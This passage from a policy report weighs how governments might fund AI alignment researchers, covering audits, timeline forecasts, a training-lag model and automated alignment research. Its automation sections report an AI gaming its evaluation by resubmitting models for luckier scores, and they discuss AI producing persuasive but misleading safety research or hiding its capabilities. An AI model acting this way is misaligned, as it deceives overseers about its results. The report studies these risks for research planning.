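Alignment training and red-teaming have obvious commercial value, but companies have less reason to pay outsiders to study scheming. The table understates the amount of work on scheming, since labs and non-profits often publish it on their own websites and Silva assigned each paper to a single subject. Still, if a government simply funded more of what academics already publish as AI safety, much of the money would go to research that companies want anyway.

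Funding a narrow topic doesn't stop people from relabelling existing work to fit it. The United States gives companies a tax credit for research, and Romer notes that tax officials rejected 20% to 30% of the spending that companies claimed each year. Those officials had legal powers and access to the accounts, while an alignment funder usually has only a proposal and a few expert reviewers. Myers's estimates for medical research also suggest that a call for proposals will mainly attract people who already do similar work.

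Researchers can use statistics to check whether a safety test is mainly measuring capability. They give many models general tests in subjects such as mathematics and reasoning, combine each model's results into one capability score, and then give the same models the safety test. If the correlation between the two scores is 0.9, the capability score accounts for 81% of the variation in the safety score (0.9²), so a developer can expect to do better on the safety test just by building a more capable model. Ren, Basart and colleagues applied this method in *Safetywashing* (2024) and found high correlations for many popular safety benchmarks.

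A high correlation between scores on a safety test and general capability suggests that companies will improve those scores without public help. The improvement can still be valuable, since a model that knows more may give users fewer false answers. But a funder could reasonably give priority to measures that stay flat or get worse as models become more capable, because progress on those is less likely to happen by itself. Checking for this correlation works only for research that produces a score, which excludes most theory, and researchers could learn to design tests that pass the check.

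A government can probably favour alignment to a useful degree, but not through a general programme in AI or even in "AI safety". It would have to fund research on specific neglected questions, support researchers long enough to pursue it, and check afterwards what they did.

### Evaluators that the law may require

Governments also create demand for researchers when they require AI models to be tested, but they currently employ few people to do it. The 2025 count of jobs lists about 50 people at the European AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models, and about 10 at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both figures are outsiders' guesses at how many staff work on safety, and the count classes them as governance jobs, so it may omit some technical staff. The American centre has a budget of about $10 million, so if each employee costs $200,000, it could afford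 at most 50 people, with nothing left for computing.

Illinois may create more jobs than either. A law signed in July 2026 makes it the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). If ten companies need an audit and each audit takes eight people six months, the law will support the equivalent of 40 full-time jobs. That is far fewer than the 2,000 people who complete fellowships in a year, but the audits recur annually and don't depend on a grant, so the jobs could last, unlike fellowships.

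Congress could create many more posts for government evaluators. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals, none of which was law as of 4 December 2026. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. If it placed twenty at each of ten companies, that would create 200 posts, several times the number the American centre could pay for now. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so it might require fewer evaluators.

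Congress may pass none of these bills, so training hundreds of people because of them would be unwise. Illinois's law is a firmer basis for planning, although the state could amend it before 2028. The type of training needed also depends on details that regulators and auditors have yet to settle. Checking whether a company followed its own published safety rules takes audit experience and a good understanding of AI. Detecting whether a model conceals what it can do is a research problem, and few academics work on it. Only 24 of Silva's 2,182 papers were mainly about dangerous-capability evaluations or third-party auditing, though the 422 on red-teaming involve many of the same skills.

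Consultancies could supply some of the auditors quickly, since Schons and colleagues found several that could handle a difficult technical task at short notice. But many consultancies also sell AI services, and a consultancy that hopes to win work from a frontier lab may hesitate to fail that lab in an audit. Public funding for independent evaluators would help, particularly if it paid for experienced staff to train new ones on real audits.

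## Whether people trained now will be ready in time

The first Illinois audits are due in 2028. Someone who starts a British doctorate in autumn 2027 will finish in 2030 or 2031, and an American doctorate will usually take until at least 2032. An experienced researcher from another field, who needs a year or two to learn about alignment, could be ready by 2028 or 2029. Someone who already does machine learning research could finish a short fellowship within six months. Whether any of these people will be ready in time depends on how long human researchers will be needed, and informed people's estimates of that differ by more than a decade.

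Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and perhaps within a couple of months. He published this prediction on 13 November in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). He also expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was most of a decade away.

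In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a podcast episode from 27 November, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives about a 20% chance that AI will improve itself so quickly that it surpasses every human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation is 2040. The other guest, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, puts the chance of such rapid improvement before 2029 at more than 50%. They mainly disagree about whether better AI can keep producing still better AI without more computing power or data.

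If Kokotajlo is right, a doctoral student who starts in 2027 will probably graduate too late. If full automation comes in 2040, the same student could do about nine years of research after a British doctorate.

The best outside evidence on the current pace of AI progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an evaluation organisation, studied the company for 11 weeks. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. Estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

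### How good have recent forecasts been?

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that nearly all predicted progress that was too slow. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and developments they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

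The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey that asked when AI would solve an open problem of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize. The median answer was about 2054, but AI solved one in September 2026.

This is a good reason to take Patel's and Kokotajlo's forecasts seriously, but it doesn't show that they are right. Many of the errors Todd describes happened because progress sped up after 2024 and stayed fast, so they are closer to one surprise than to a dozen. The errors also mostly concern test scores and company revenue. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now.

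American forecasts of a shortage of physicists, by contrast, overestimated demand, and the jobs never appeared. A government would be unwise to build a training programme around a single date. The programme should be worth having whether AI overtakes researchers in 2028 or 2040.

### What a delay costs

A simple model shows how much the training lag matters. Suppose there is a constant risk, at a rate of h per year, that human research labour stops mattering. This could happen because AI does the research better, or because companies have already made the decisions that the research was meant to inform. The chance that a person's research still matters after t years is then e^(−ht). If a career lasts 20 years and begins after a training lag of L years, the expected number of useful years is:

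∫ from L to L + 20 of e^(−ht) dt = (e^(−hL) − e^(−h(L + 20))) / h

| Training lag | h = 5% | h = 10% | h = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months (short fellowship) | 12.3 | 8.2 | 2.9 |
| Two years (mid-career move) | 11.4 | 7.1 | 1.8 |
| Six years (doctorate and some further experience) | 9.4 | 4.7 | 0.5 |

At h = 30%, there is only a 17% chance that human research will still matter after six years. If it does, it will matter for another 3.3 years on average, so a researcher who starts then can expect about 0.6 years of useful work. Starting after six months is worth about five times as much. At h = 10%, it is worth only 1.7 times as much as starting after six years.

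Erdil's median of 2040 corresponds to an h of about 5%, and his 20% chance of an explosion before 2029 to about 11%. The two rates differ because they describe different events and because he has no reason to assume that the risk is constant. Kokotajlo's forecast implies an h of at least 33%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Patel's summary of the view of Christiano, an alignment researcher. It gives a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year, which corresponds to an h of about 41%. But people could still do useful research for some time after AI surpasses them at most tasks, so these rates may all be too high for this purpose.

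Several of the model's assumptions favour the short fellowship. The most important are that students contribute nothing while they train and that both routes produce equally good researchers.

Doctoral students also do useful research before they graduate. If a student does half as much as a trained researcher from the third year onwards, the doctorate's value rises from 4.7 to 6.1 years at h = 10%, and from 0.5 to 1.2 years at h = 30%. The model doesn't include a student's option to leave early for an urgent job.

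The routes also don't produce equally productive researchers. If students contribute nothing during training, a doctorate would have to make someone 1.7 times as productive to compensate for the delay at h = 10%, which seems quite possible, and 5.2 times as productive at h = 30%, which is much harder to believe. However, six months is usually enough only for people who have already spent years learning to do research, and a government can't give a 22-year-old graduate that experience by choosing the faster programme.

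The model also assumes that a researcher produces the same amount every year, but AI may make researchers much more productive before it replaces them. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working if the company's pace of progress has doubled. Part of that progress comes from larger computers, so methods must be improving more than twice as fast as before, perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If these are equally important and computing power has grown no faster than before, labour must have increased by a factor of four to nine, the square of the speed-up. Cotra raises this to about ten because good ideas get harder to find.

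This is a rough estimate for capability research at one company, and alignment researchers may benefit less. But even a much smaller effect would change the results. If AI raises each researcher's output at a rate of 20% a year, this cancels out 20 percentage points of h. A doctorate begun at h = 30% is then worth 4.7 years of research at today's productivity, instead of 0.5.

Someone unsure which forecast to believe can average the results. If h is equally likely to be 5% or 30%, a doctorate is worth about 5.0 useful years, and 94% of that value comes from the possibility that h is 5%. Government funding for doctorates is therefore useful mostly if AI progresses slowly. It may still be sensible, since nobody knows that progress will be fast.

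### Could AI do most of the research?

If AI can do alignment research, a government might do better to buy computing power than to train people. Resolution, Irving's new organisation, expects most of its impact to come from automation. Its founders point out that AI has been able to run experiments since late 2025 and has more recently begun to do mathematical research. They plan to use theory and experiments to check each other, so that fewer of the models' mistakes get through. They also want to collect data on how experienced researchers choose problems, so that models can learn to do the same. They are not confident that this will work in time.

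The strongest evidence so far comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 to retrain small language models to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. Five copies of Claude worked on each problem in parallel. Each copy read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method and wrote a short paper on it before seeing any results. After a separate monitor approved the code, the copy trained the small model for about 30 minutes and received scores on several tests. It could then read what the other copies had found and try again, for up to 48 hours. The researchers rejected any method that made the small model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

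For all ten behaviours, the leading method also improved the model's score on a test that Claude had never seen. The researchers compared Claude with 28 people who had an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety and who proposed ideas for seven of the ten behaviours. Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Each copy of Claude cost about $4 an hour, so five copies cost about $130 over that time, excluding the hardware for training. The people were paid $150 an hour for up to eight hours, or up to $1,200 each.

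The comparison was unfair to the people, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Each person submitted an idea without being able to test and improve it, while Claude's best result came from about 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. The experiment also took place largely at Anthropic, which sells Claude. But these flaws don't as easily explain why Claude did no better when it started from a person's idea than when it chose its own. That result suggests that on problems like these, Claude no longer needs an experienced researcher to pick the method.

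In a more realistic trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated test of the ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after full alignment training. The early version had already received some alignment training, and the test doesn't measure how the model would behave in situations that nobody thought to include.

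### The results that are hard to check

Claude could tell whether a method was working because all ten behaviours had good tests, but much alignment research has no such test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI could therefore, even without trying to deceive anyone, produce convincing research that leads people to release a dangerous model. Irving and Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the paper, are now at Resolution trying to solve this problem.

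Their argument starts from the fact that nobody can safely give a very powerful AI the chance to do serious harm and see what happens. Researchers have to draw conclusions from indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and people may consistently misjudge such evidence. If developers train AI to produce research that people approve of, the errors that remain will tend to be the ones people don't notice.

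Combining the evidence is also difficult. Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or secretly hostile, and each of ten studies gets a result that is twice as likely if the model is safe. If the studies are independent, the chance that the model is hostile falls to about 0.1%. If all ten rely on the same mistaken assumption about how models work, they may provide only as much evidence as one study, which would leave the chance at about 33%. AI researchers that are copies of one another are particularly likely to share assumptions, and they can produce so many studies that people struggle to find the connections between them.

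People can also miss an error when someone is trying to help them find it. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Irving describes experiments at OpenAI in which two people debated a physics problem in front of a judge who didn't know the answer. A debater could win with a false argument so complicated that neither side could find the flaw, even though the honest debater suspected there was one. If AI's research is this hard to check, hiring more people to check it will not be enough, and someone will also have to invent better ways of checking.

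Chen and colleagues accept much of this argument. They suggest that people choose or build the tests, AI search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods. Even with good tests, the AI broke the rules in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting the same model to get a luckier score. The monitoring caught these cases, but the researchers warn that a system that optimized harder for its score might manipulate the evaluation itself.

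Capability research is easier to automate than alignment research because its results, like those in mathematics, are easier to check. Patel notes that AI companies mostly want to know whether a new training method works, and they can measure that quickly. AI may therefore take over capability research while alignment still needs people. Alignment researchers would keep their jobs for longer, but their field would fall further behind capability research.

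Governments will also want people to advise them. For its study of Anthropic, METR needed a team to negotiate access, interview about 15 employees, and decide what it could publish after the company's redactions. AI could have analysed much of the data. But a minister deciding whether to restrict a company's models can't simply rely on the company's own AI, and will probably want an adviser who can answer questions from parliament and take responsibility for a mistake. Governments may still need such advisers even if AI becomes the better researcher, though far fewer than a research field employs.

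### What automation does to the demand for people

Automation can increase or reduce the number of researchers a field needs. Suppose AI does 80% of the work in a typical project and people do the other 20%. Each person can then complete five times as many projects. Funders would need only a fifth as many people to complete the same number of projects as before, but twice as many to complete ten times that number.

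The number of alignment projects could plausibly grow, because the field has many untested ideas and AI makes them easier to test. Demand would be highest for people who can choose a good question or notice a misleading result. According to Bowkis and colleagues, people set the research directions and judge what the experiments show in the early stages of automation. Later, they act more like a funding agency assessing the work it has paid for. Few people who have just finished a three-month fellowship could do either job well.

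Beginners are more exposed to automation, since AI can already do many of the tasks they usually learn on. Clark describes a set of 82 entry-level research tasks, such as spotting invented data or recognising that an experiment has reached a dead end. The best AI system scored 68.3% in the results he reported in June 2026, and newer models have come out since. Laboratories may soon have little reason to hire assistants to run experiments.

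This could make the shortage of senior researchers worse, because people learn which problems to pursue through long experience and intensive mentoring. Hiring only experienced people, as Resolution plans to, may be reasonable for one laboratory, particularly if it expects superintelligence within a few years. But if every laboratory does the same and AI develops more slowly, the field will have lost a generation of people who could have supervised it. Resolution's founders suggest creating positions similar to postdocs for younger researchers with their own ideas. Public money would help, because later employers get most of the benefit of training someone.

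### Spending that makes sense under both forecasts

Paying experienced researchers to move into alignment now does well under every forecast considered here. A two-year transition keeps over 90% of the value of a six-month one at h = 5%, and more than 60% even at h = 30%. Statisticians and economists who already lead research groups are particularly useful because they can judge AI-produced work in their own subjects. The number of suitable people will limit how much a government can spend this way.

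Longer awards for people who have already completed a fellowship are also fairly safe, because they can contribute from the start. The funder could let them spend part of the award on computing, so that they can use AI for more of the work as AI improves.

New tests may become more valuable with automation, since AI can search for solutions only when something measures success. Many tests will need regular replacement as models improve. By September 2026, models scored 94% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems on which Todd had predicted 32% by the end of that year. Paying a permanent team to keep producing tests would therefore make more sense than commissioning one large set. Secure computing facilities would also help both human and AI researchers, and Resolution thinks companies may refuse to share their best models with outsiders who lack good security. The buildings and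 security arrangements would keep their value longer than the processors, which soon become outdated.

Expanding an existing institute is safer than founding a new one if time may be short. Ignoring any limit on how long it lasts, a new institute that takes 18 months to begin work loses about 36% of its expected value at h = 30%, but only 7% at h = 5%. A new institute might still be worth the wait if it would be much better.

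Doctorates are the hardest to justify if AI timelines are short, but a government can reduce the risk. It can place students with groups whose projects need help now, encourage them to publish from the second year, and let them take leave to work for an evaluator without losing their funding. It should also tell applicants that the jobs may change completely before they graduate.

Governments can also influence how much time there is. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the right time to slow AI development is now. If governments did slow it, h would fall and people in training would become more valuable. If h fell from 30% to 10%, the expected value of a doctorate would rise more than eightfold. A slowdown would also be worth more if people were ready to use the extra time.
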